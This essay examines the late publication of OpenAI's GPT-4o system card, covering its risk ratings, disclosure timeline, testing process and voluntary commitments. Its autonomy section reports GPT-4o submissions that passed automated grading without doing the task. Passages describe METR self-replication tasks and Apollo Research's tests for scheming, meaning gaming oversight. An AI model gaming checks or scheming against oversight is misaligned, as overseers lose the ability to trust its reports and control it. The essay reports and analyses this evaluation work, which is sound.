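# OpenAI's late system card for GPT-4o

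## What OpenAI told the public about GPT-4o's risks, and when

GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") is an artificial intelligence model released on 13 May 2024 by OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes a single neural network that takes in text, sound, images and video and produces text, sound and images. Speech was the main novelty. ChatGPT could already hold spoken conversations, but it used three models in sequence: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply and one turned the reply into sound. This took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds on average, depending on which model wrote the reply, and lost everything a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. GPT-4o took about a third of a second. OpenAI also included the model in ChatGPT's free tier from the start.

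A system card is a developer's public report on a model's capabilities, limits, safety tests and safeguards; some developers call theirs a model card. OpenAI had written such cards for GPT-4 and for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It published the one for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the model's public release. Whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it, whether it published the results, and whether it published them in time are separate questions, which critics and defenders of the company can easily confuse. Answering them requires knowing what OpenAI had disclosed by which date, and that takes some care to establish because the company has since edited its launch page.

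### How the 2023 framework rated a model

The risk ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy on catastrophic risks that the company issued on 18 December 2023. "Catastrophic" here means a risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability of a model to carry out long chains of actions by itself. In each category it rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low meant that the category was not yet a significant problem. The next two levels began roughly here:

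| Category | Medium: the model can | High: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example with a more than twofold saving of time | find and develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| CBRN | give experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or help anyone with basic training to create a threat |
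| Persuasion | produce content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | match the persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | do open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward self-improvement |

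OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. They are also far apart. In persuasion, a Medium rating covers everything from the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed to just short of that of a figure who can persuade a whole country.

Under the framework, every category got two ratings. For the pre-mitigation rating, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards, including versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse, to find the worst case it could. For the post-mitigation rating, it ran the same tests on a version with safeguards, such as trained refusals. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. It could therefore release a model that rated High before mitigation if safeguards lowered the rating to Medium or below.

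A High rating in one category was enough to block deployment, whatever the model's ratings in the other three. A model's overall rating is therefore its highest rating in any category, a rule that the framework only implies but OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states outright. A rating of Medium rather than Low did not affect whether OpenAI could release a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do. The company's leadership made the decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse it.

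OpenAI committed to keeping a public Scorecard frequently updated. The framework contains a template with a row for each of the four categories, a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", and columns for risk before and after mitigation. Several pages of sample test results follow, grouped by the rating they would support. Readers of the framework therefore knew in some detail what a scorecard for GPT-4o should look like.

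The 2023 version of this scheme was in force throughout the relevant months. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scorecard with documents it calls Capabilities Reports, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle persuasion risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

### From 13 May to 8 August 2024

On 13 May OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image input and text output; speech and video were to follow over the coming weeks and months. In a short passage on safety, the announcement said that OpenAI had evaluated the model under its framework and that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". It mentioned automated and human evaluations of versions with and without safeguards, and red teaming (trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses) by more than 70 outside experts. It gave no ratings for individual categories,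 named no tests for the catastrophic risks and reported no test results. It referred readers to a "forthcoming system card" for further details but gave no date for it.

Six weeks later, OpenAI still had not published the card. It had planned to give a small group of subscribers an early version of the voice feature in late June, but on 25 June it postponed this, saying in a post quoted by Digital Trends (2024) that it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". On 18 July it released a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. In the announcement, it again referred to a forthcoming system card for GPT-4o, this time along with a forthcoming "Preparedness scorecard".

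OpenAI later added a scorecard to the launch page. Archived copies from 13 May and 24 July do not have one, but a copy from 26 July has a few sentences near the bottom under the heading "Risk Scorecard". In them OpenAI repeated that it deploys only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below, explained that the highest category determines the overall level, and rated GPT-4o Medium overall, both before and after mitigation. It gave no separate ratings for the four categories, and had still not added them in the first days of August. The section was labelled "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch. Perhaps OpenAI settled the rating internally that day, but it did not publish the section until late July.

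OpenAI released the voice feature, advanced Voice Mode, to its first users on 30 July. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reproduces the company's post from that day, which announced the feature for a small group of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. This time OpenAI gave a little more detail about safety. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that more than 100 outside red teamers had tested the voice capabilities across 45 languages, that it had trained the model to speak in only four preset voices, and that it had built systems to block any other voice. The announcement also said that a detailed report on GPT-4o's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations would come in early August, a line that the technology site iClarified reprinted.

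OpenAI met that date, publishing the full card on 8 August with a rating for each category. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted from it on his blog the same day.

OpenAI published the card, which deals mainly with speech, nine days after the public first used the voice mode. A defender of the company could reasonably measure the delay from that date for the parts about imitated voices or identifying speakers, but not for the catastrophic-risk ratings. OpenAI based those ratings mainly on tests of the model's text capabilities, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could use the text features from May onward. Persuasion was the only category that OpenAI also tested in audio, and the card's only Medium rating came from text.

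### The launch page as it reads today

Someone who opens the launch page now will get a different impression of all this. The page still bears the date 13 May 2024. Below the safety passage is a section called "ChatGPT-4o Risk Scorecard", again with the label "Updated May 8, 2024", and in it a complete table:

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
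| CBRN | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

OpenAI did not publish its ratings for each category at launch, although the page, taken at face value, shows that it did. The page also shows that OpenAI had made those ratings by 8 May. The archived copies are the best evidence that publication came later. OpenAI's own words of 18 July support this, since a company would not describe a scorecard as forthcoming if it had been on the website for two months. The table must have been added after the July version of the section, which had only the overall rating. A few lines above the table, the page still refers to the "forthcoming system card", a phrase left over from the original text.

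The current page is not evidence of what a reader could have learned in May, and an account that relies on it will get the chronology wrong. The update does not show that OpenAI intended to mislead, since companies often update their web pages and the ratings in the table match those in the card.

### What each disclosure revealed

We can measure how much the public learned at each step by counting the sets of post-mitigation ratings that were still possible. With four categories and four levels in each, there were 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible sets at the start. The May statement ruled out High and Critical in every category, which left only Low and Medium, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets.

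The statement added little beyond OpenAI's word that it had carried out the assessment. Under its framework, OpenAI had already committed not to deploy a model rated above Medium after mitigation in any category. Anyone who trusted the company to follow that policy could have worked out the same 16 possible sets of ratings from the fact that GPT-4o was on sale. Readers without that trust had no particular reason to believe the statement either.

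The July note added very little to that. If the overall rating is the highest category rating, an overall rating of Medium means that at least one category is Medium and none is higher. This excludes only the set of ratings in which all four categories are Low, and leaves 15 possible sets. One category is Medium in four of these sets, two are in six, three are in four, and all four are in one. OpenAI could have published the same note about a model with any of these 15 sets of ratings.

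According to OpenAI's August system card, the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in every other category. That recommendation describes the model before mitigation, but the ratings after mitigation can be inferred from the July note, which indicated that something was still Medium with safeguards in place. Since safeguards should not raise a Low rating, persuasion is the only candidate. The table now on the launch page shows the same ratings. The safeguards therefore did not lower the persuasion rating, whereas in the framework's hypothetical template they lowered it from Medium to Low.

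The missing detail made no difference to the release decision, since OpenAI was free to release a model with any of the 16 sets of ratings. But people outside the company use the ratings for other purposes. Before August, a biosecurity official could not rule out that GPT-4o gave weapons experts meaningful help, which is what a Medium rating in the CBRN category would have meant. An election official, in a year with a US presidential election, could not tell that persuasion was the category rated Medium.

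A system card also gives readers evidence for disputing a rating, which the sentence from May did not, and this is probably worth more than the rating itself. OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbot conversations from GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human material in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI placed the model just over the threshold for Medium. In a separate study of voice, AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human ones, and OpenAI rated voice Low. The framework defines Medium as persuasiveness "comparable" to typical human-written content. By that definition, material that beat professional writing in a quarter of comparisons might belong well inside Medium, and 78 percent of the human effect is not obviously Low. OpenAI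 says it applied thresholds registered in advance, but the persuasion section omits their values, so readers can't settle the question, though they can see what information to ask for.

The system card is limited by being OpenAI's own account of its own tests. OpenAI did not release the 172 hacking challenges behind the cybersecurity rating, so nobody else can judge how hard they were. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check on autonomy by running its own tests and publishing a separate report. According to the card, OpenAI's outside red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, which means they were still testing the model about six weeks after its public release.

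## What had been tested before the launch

We cannot tell from the system card's lateness how well OpenAI had tested GPT-4o by 13 May, since a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or rush its tests and publish a long report on release day. The card is the main source on that testing, but it covers work from both before and after the launch. Only the earlier work could have informed the decision to release the model.

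### Dating the evidence

In the card, OpenAI gives dates for some of this work and not for the rest:

| Evidence | When it was gathered |
|---|---|
| Framework tests in the four risk categories | During development, with a final round before launch; no dates for individual tests |
| Outside red teaming | Early March to late June, so on both sides of the launch |
| METR and Apollo Research assessments | After the launch |
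| Tests of the voice safeguards | No date |
| Study of how persuasive the voice is | No date |

OpenAI describes the last round of framework tests as "a final sweep before model launch". The phrase is ambiguous because by August GPT-4o had launched twice, with text in May and voice at the end of July. The scorecard is labeled 8 May, which suggests that the sweep, or at least the part about text, came before the May release. The Washington Post's sources, including those who criticized the process, also placed the tests before that release.

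The red teamers worked in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. OpenAI reported more red teamers in August than in May, so many of them probably joined after the launch. Testers in the last phase used the voice mode in the iPhone app, which also suggests that this phase took place after the text release. Every phase used versions of the model that could take in and produce audio, and OpenAI asked the testers to concentrate on the safeguards for speech, so even the work done before May was aimed largely at the voice mode rather than the text release.

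The tests of the voice safeguards also concern the July release. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the "deployed" one, which must mean the version behind the voice mode, since the May release did not handle sound. When asked to identify a speaker by voice alone, the early version correctly refused 83 percent of the time and the deployed version 98 percent. On questions about a speaker's traits, such as accent or intelligence, the early version responded correctly 60 percent of the time and the deployed version 84 percent. For the text and image features available from May, OpenAI covered most non-catastrophic risks in a footnote, saying it had found none beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and the image-reading version of GPT-4.

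The web and PDF versions of the card are both dated 8 August 2024, but they give different rates at which GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers. The web version gives 99 percent for text tests and 100 percent for audio tests, while the PDF gives 95 and 93 percent. This suggests that OpenAI revised the card without changing its date.

### What the framework tests found

To test cybersecurity skills, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a standard set of hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19 percent of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones, and 1 percent of the professional ones, which is at most two tasks. It often started sensibly and corrected errors in its own code, but failed to try another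 strategy when its first did not work.

These scores are far below what a High rating required, which was breaking into hardened targets without human help. They are weaker evidence for choosing between Low and Medium, because the framework separated those ratings by how much more productive a model makes a human attacker. OpenAI tested what GPT-4o could do alone and reports no measurement of how much it speeds up a skilled person.

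For biology, OpenAI did measure how much the model helped people. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, to write questions covering the whole process of creating a biological threat. It then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Without that last version, refusals could have hidden how much help the model was able to give. OpenAI shows the results only in a chart, and in the text it states only that the model did not reach its Medium threshold. GPT-4o scored 69 percent on an automated test of practical laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. The card also contains no tests of chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, although the Low rating on the launch page is for the whole CBRN category.

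Persuasion was the only category near a boundary. OpenAI called it borderline because text only "marginally" crossed the threshold for Medium, in the study where GPT-4o beat professional writers in three of twelve comparisons. The chart on the web page covers three topics (abortion, the minimum wage and immigration) and separates liberals from conservatives. OpenAI probably reached twelve by counting each of these six combinations twice, once for AI articles and once for chatbot conversations.

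OpenAI does not say whether the model's three wins out of twelve include wins by any margin or only statistically significant ones. If any margin was enough, a model exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six times, so three wins would suggest that it is slightly less persuasive. If only statistically significant wins counted, three is a lot, since chance alone would produce less than one.

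For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured the shift in their preferences between hypothetical parties. The web version has the figures:

| | Immediate effect | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
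| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

In conversation, GPT-4o had only 65 percent of the effect that humans had, a smaller share than in clips. A week later, almost all of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared, but so had most of the human effect, so the fading was not specific to the model.

To test model autonomy, OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and keep running, such as setting up another language model on a rented server. In 100 trials, it completed individual steps but never a whole task. A few attempts passed the automated grading, but people who read them found that the model had not done the task. In one case, it had started a server with the right interface but no language model behind it. Checking such results by hand takes time, which is relevant to the dispute over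 how long OpenAI spent on testing.

GPT-4o did better at ordinary programming. It solved 63 percent of the coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews on the first try and 95 percent within a hundred tries. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, it solved 19 percent, and it failed all ten trials of machine-learning engineering tasks designed by METR. OpenAI gave the Low rating because the model could not "robustly take autonomous actions", so the rating depends on reliability.

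The day after the card appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, welcomed it on the forum LessWrong but complained that OpenAI had described the tests in too little detail. Stein-Perlman thought the hacking test was well designed, but wanted OpenAI to release the tasks, or a small random sample, or at least explain where they came from. Google DeepMind had already shared tasks of this kind. On biology, Stein-Perlman thought the chart showed that GPT-4o clearly helped people, which OpenAI's text did not mention. GPT-4o could give some help and still be rated Low, since a Medium rating required meaningfully better help for experts, but OpenAI did not publish how much help would have counted as Medium.

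Stein-Perlman also questioned whether OpenAI had tested the model at its best. Better prompts, or better software to let it use tools and check its work, might have raised the scores. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of methods" to draw out the model's abilities, including special training where relevant, but it gives few details outside the biology study. Readers therefore cannot tell how close the scores are to the best GPT-4o could do.

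### The outside assessments

METR and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, could have helped address that doubt, but they did their work after the May release, too late to affect the decision to launch.

METR tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o on 86 tasks in 31 groups, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use, and compared it with people working under various time limits. (The web version of the card has 77 tasks in 30 groups.) METR chose tasks that a model would need to be able to do before it could spread by itself or speed up AI research. According to the PDF, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. This is reassuring about the model, because the public had already had access to roughly the same ability for more than a year.

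Apollo Research ran 14 tasks to test GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which Apollo defines as gaming oversight mechanisms to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was strong at answering questions about what other people believe and moderate at answering questions about itself. It was weak when it had to use such knowledge while acting, for instance by noticing that it could solve a task only by modifying itself. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. However, Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities, so the result is less firm than it would be after a more determined attempt.

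OpenAI could have arranged such work earlier, as it sometimes did for later models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, for example, describes tests of GPT-5 before its release.

### The week before the launch

Four weeks before the card came out, the Washington Post reported on how OpenAI had carried out the framework tests. The article, *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024), which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new testing procedure so that OpenAI could meet the May launch date its leaders had set. GPT-4o was the company's first big opportunity to apply the framework. The testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained.

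Before the testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the launch. One of the three objected that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated the procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to the multimedia features OpenAI had held back to continue its safety work. The voice mode did come later, which confirms the delay; The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* gave autumn as the expected date at the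 time. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more detailed defence. He said the tests did take place in one week, which was enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". He had expected the problem, and in April had agreed with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. He denied that the team had skimped on the tests, but said that working this way was "just not the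 best way to do it" and that the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again.

Critics and OpenAI agree that the testing lasted a single week and that this was uncomfortably short. The party is weak evidence of anything worse, since companies routinely plan launches in advance and the fallback let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But a fallback is useful only if the tests can reveal a problem in the time available and the advisers have time to notice it. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is therefore the most worrying detail in the article, and it comes from the company's side.

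The Post also quoted two former employees. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushed safety work before product releases, but he had left in February, before the tests in question. Both remarks support the view that OpenAI had a wider problem, though neither is direct evidence about the week in May. A Wall Street Journal article from September 2024, summarized in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, also supports this view. It reported employees' complaints of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing.

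### What the card can settle

The GPT-4o System Card confirms that OpenAI tested the model in all four categories. Its description of tests during development is consistent with the Preparedness team member's account of rehearsals and of tests on an earlier version. The card does not contradict the Post, because OpenAI does not state how long the final sweep lasted. OpenAI also does not state which version of the model produced each score, or which results the Safety Advisory Group had seen when it gave its advice. The voice persuasion study, at least, must have started before the week or ended after it, because OpenAI questioned participants again a week after the experiment.

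The scores support the decision to release the model. Blocking it would have been justified only if the tests had missed a High rating. The model solved almost no hacking tasks above high-school level and never completed a self-replication task, so it was not close to High in those categories. In persuasion it had only just reached Medium. The published text does not support the same confidence about biology.

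But low scores are poor evidence that the process was sound. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, and a shortage of time makes the second explanation more likely. METR's later finding makes it unlikely that the tests greatly underestimated the model's autonomy, but it does not show that one week would have been enough to test a model closer to the limit, where small differences in effort could change the rating.

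To judge the process, outsiders would need to know when each test was run, which version of the model was tested, and how long the Safety Advisory Group had with the results. OpenAI published none of this in the card. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies.

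## Whether the delay broke a commitment

Outsiders could not see how OpenAI ran its tests, but anyone could see that it had not published the results. Zach Stein-Perlman complained about this repeatedly on LessWrong in the summer of 2024, arguing that the company was not doing what it had promised. The argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI promised to publish safety reports on its models and a scorecard of their risk ratings.
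2. The promise covered GPT-4o.
3. OpenAI had to keep it by the day it released the model.
4. OpenAI published neither the report nor the ratings for each category until August.

Nobody disputes the dates. The other premises depend on OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 and its own Preparedness Framework of December 2023. OpenAI and the other companies that made the White House commitments clearly promised public reports, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4o was powerful enough to need one. Although the framework clearly applied to GPT-4o, OpenAI did not explicitly state in it that the scorecard would be public. Neither text sets a date for publication.

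### The promise to the White House

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight numbered commitments. In the sixth, the companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them), important limits on the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI's August card covers all of this, but its short safety passage in May covered far less.

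The sixth commitment has no deadline. Read literally, it would allow a company to publish its report years after a release, which nobody can have intended. When a contract has no deadline, courts usually require performance within a reasonable time. The commitments are not a contract, but the same standard seems fair here, and it makes the reason for the delay important. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, warned in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments left "many details to be decided", and the date of publication was one of them.

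### Whether GPT-4o was powerful enough

The companies limited these promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As examples of that frontier, they named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that the commitments would not apply to a new system only as capable as GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023).

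A defender of OpenAI could cite its launch announcement, in which the company wrote that GPT-4o performed as well on English text and code as GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 introduced in November 2023. OpenAI called GPT-4o a "GPT-4 level model" that it could now offer to many more people, and asked users to report tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo still did better.

But the test is whether a model is more powerful overall, and English text and code are only part of that. GPT-4o was much better in other languages and at understanding images and sound. OpenAI also reported in the card that GPT-4o beat the final GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of 22 medical tests and raised the score on one set of US medical licensing questions from 78 to 89 percent.

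Whether the commitment covered GPT-4o depends largely on the word "current". If it means July 2023, as CNAS assumed, GPT-4o had to surpass the original GPT-4, and it probably did. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, GPT-4o had to surpass GPT-4 Turbo and the best models of OpenAI's rivals, and it is less clear that it did. The named examples favour the July 2023 reading. However, the companies meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so that reading would eventually cover every ordinary new model.

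OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence than either reading. In May it said it had evaluated GPT-4o "in line with our voluntary commitments", though this was about testing, not publication. In August it presented the card itself as consistent with its commitments to the White House. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* included GPT-4o in a list of system cards released "since signing the voluntary commitments". The update mainly concerns later pledges, made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. But the passage on system cards must refer to the White House commitments, because it lists cards from before either summit and repeats much of the sixth commitment's wording.

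The same list includes the card for GPT-4's ability to read images. GPT-4 was one of the models a new model had to surpass, so OpenAI apparently thought a new kind of input was enough to require a report. GPT-4o added speech, which was a bigger change.

GPT-4o was probably within the scope of the commitments, since OpenAI cited them when it published the model's card and could hardly argue afterward that they had never applied. There is some evidence the other way. A company can publish more than it promised and take credit for doing so, and GPT-4 Turbo is also missing from the list, which suggests that OpenAI did not think every improved version of GPT-4 needed a card. OpenAI therefore owed the public a report on GPT-4o, which it eventually published, but it did not miss any date in the text of the commitments.

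### The scorecard

In the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to maintain a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" that would track risk "across each of the risk categories", before and after mitigation. Stein-Perlman took this to mean a public table with a rating for each category. Neither the sentence in May nor the overall rating that OpenAI added to the launch page in late July met that standard.

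OpenAI did not use the word "public" in these passages. The framework has a clause granting access to "the Preparedness Framework, reports and decisions", but only to the board and OpenAI's staff. If the scorecard was an internal tool, OpenAI may have complied in full, since the label on the launch page suggests that OpenAI had rated the model by 8 May.

Stein-Perlman's reading is still the better one. The scorecard is one of the framework's three sections, and OpenAI told readers that it would "indicate our current assessments" there. The clause on internal access is a weak objection because it also covers the framework itself, which OpenAI published on its website, so the clause is best read as a minimum. By July 2024 OpenAI was also treating the scorecard as intended for the public. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024) said that the company planned to use the forthcoming card and scorecard to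 share details of the risks that outside testers had found.

The scorecard's due date is harder to establish, because OpenAI wrote only "frequently" in the framework and did not tie the scorecard to the release of a model. OpenAI set definite intervals for other commitments in the framework. The Preparedness team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, safety drills would take place at least once a year, and testing would include every doubling of the effective computing power used in training.

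Even so, a scorecard that still omitted the company's flagship model 87 days after its release was not "current" or "frequently updated" in any meaningful sense. This is the closest OpenAI came to breaking the letter of a promise, and it had little excuse if the ratings were ready in early May. The promise would have been of little use to the people it was meant to reassure if "frequently" were too vague to breach, as a strict reader could argue.

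Stein-Perlman also thought, with less confidence, that OpenAI should have described its tests in the scorecard. The framework offers some support for this, since OpenAI deferred "specific details on evaluations" to the scorecard section and filled that section with sample results. When the card came out, Stein-Perlman accepted that it contained the promised scorecard, except for the "unknown unknowns" row, which Stein-Perlman had never found sensible. The remaining complaint was mostly about timing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced clearer guidance on disclosure, which the 2023 version had needed.

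### What OpenAI had done before

Apart from any written promise, OpenAI had led people to expect a card on or near the day of release. In the framework it named system cards among the safety processes it already had "both before and after deployment", without specifying which of the two applied to cards. Its record up to GPT-4o was as follows:

| Model or feature | Public release | System card |
|---|---|---|
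| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day |
| Image input for GPT-4 | From 25 September 2023 | 25 September 2023 |
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023, as a preview | None |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |

OpenAI had a custom of publishing system cards, but it was not firm. There were only four earlier releases, and the most recent, GPT-4 Turbo, had no card. The custom was strongest for releases that gave the public a new kind of ability, such as reading images, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was mainly a cheaper and improved version of a model that already had a card. OpenAI presented GPT-4o as a new flagship with abilities its earlier models lacked, and announced that a card was coming, so people had good reason to expect OpenAI to treat it as it had treated GPT-4.

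GPT-4o is the only model in the table whose card came late. The delay also affected GPT-4o mini. When OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July, it told customers that the smaller model had the same safeguards as GPT-4o and referred them to the forthcoming GPT-4o card for details. For three weeks, developers were building products on GPT-4o mini without being able to read the card OpenAI had cited in support of the model's safety.

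### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained why the card took 87 days. The closest it came was a promise in the launch announcement that the card would give further details on "the full range of GPT‑4o's modalities", meaning the kinds of input and output the model handles. Speech was not yet ready for release at that point. The card's web page described the card and scorecard together as an "end-to-end safety assessment". These phrases suggest that OpenAI wanted a single report on the whole model and could not finish it until it had finished the voice mode.

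On 21 May, eight days after the launch, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices for the AI summit in Seoul. In the list, OpenAI (2024) cited its outside testing of GPT-4o as an example of its work and acknowledged that it would need more time for safety testing before major launches. It did not mention the missing system card, and publishing system cards was not one of the ten practices. On the same day, OpenAI joined other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish safety frameworks. These commitments came too late to set a deadline for GPT-4o's launch.

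The voice-mode announcement of 30 July did not explain the system card's delay either. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI said it had been improving the safety and quality of voice conversations since it first demonstrated them, including by adding safeguards against requests for violent or copyrighted content. That is a good reason for releasing voice mode late, but it does not explain why OpenAI held back results about text.

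OpenAI had another chance to address the GPT-4o card when five US senators sent twelve questions to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter of 22 July (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The senators did not ask about the card, but they requested documents showing how the company planned to meet its White House commitments and asked whether it let independent experts test its systems before release. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, his reply dealt with computing power for safety research, agreements that restricted what former employees could say, and a new safety committee. NDTV's report does not mention the card. The Decoder's account of OpenAI's posts on X after the senators' letter does not mention it either, although the posts covered the Preparedness Framework.

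The implied explanation is reasonable for part of the card. Most of it is about speech, and OpenAI was still changing its safeguards for speech during the summer. A report on the voice mode in May would have described a product that did not yet exist. Since a single neural network handles text, images and sound, OpenAI may also have worried that readers would mistake a report on text for an assessment of the whole model.

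But OpenAI could have published the text results in May and added the voice results later. It had done almost exactly this with GPT-4, which could already read images when OpenAI announced it in March 2023. The company released only the text features to the public, with a card, and published a separate card for images six months later. Doing the same for GPT-4o would have been easier in one respect, because most of the framework tests concerned text and OpenAI had run its final round of them before launch. A short report with those results and the four ratings would have settled most of the complaint. OpenAI could have labelled the report as text-only and raised the persuasion rating later if the voice study had turned out badly.

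Such a report would have taken staff time in a month when, OpenAI said, the launch had already put its teams under stress. That could justify a delay of a few weeks. Three months for a four-row table seems harder to justify, especially since OpenAI published an overall rating in July, before the card was ready. The voice mode does not fully explain the date either, because its first users had it nine days before they could read the card.

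### The purpose of publishing

A company can meet the wording of a promise and still defeat its purpose. When the framework first appeared, the blogger Zvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it "relies upon honoring its spirit". The same is true of the White House commitments, whose preamble best indicates their purpose. The White House text makes companies responsible for checking the safety of their products "before introducing them to the public". It explains that this means testing the systems, having outsiders test them, assessing their risks, and "making the results of those assessments public".

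Taken literally, the preamble therefore makes publication part of what a company must do before release, but this is probably more than the drafters meant. Publishing a result does not make a product safer in advance in the way that testing does. The preamble also sets out general principles, and the promises are in the numbered list. The preamble should not be read as adding a deadline that the companies left out of the sixth commitment.

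The sixth commitment, though, also suggests that the information was due by the model's release. In it, the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known abilities and limits of the systems they use, and people began using GPT-4o on 13 May. The companies also promised to report the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether a model was fit for deployment, and such results exist before the model is deployed.

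Judged by this purpose, the delay was a failure, but a limited one, because OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. The public lost the chance to examine the evidence while GPT-4o was new and spreading quickly through ChatGPT's free tier.

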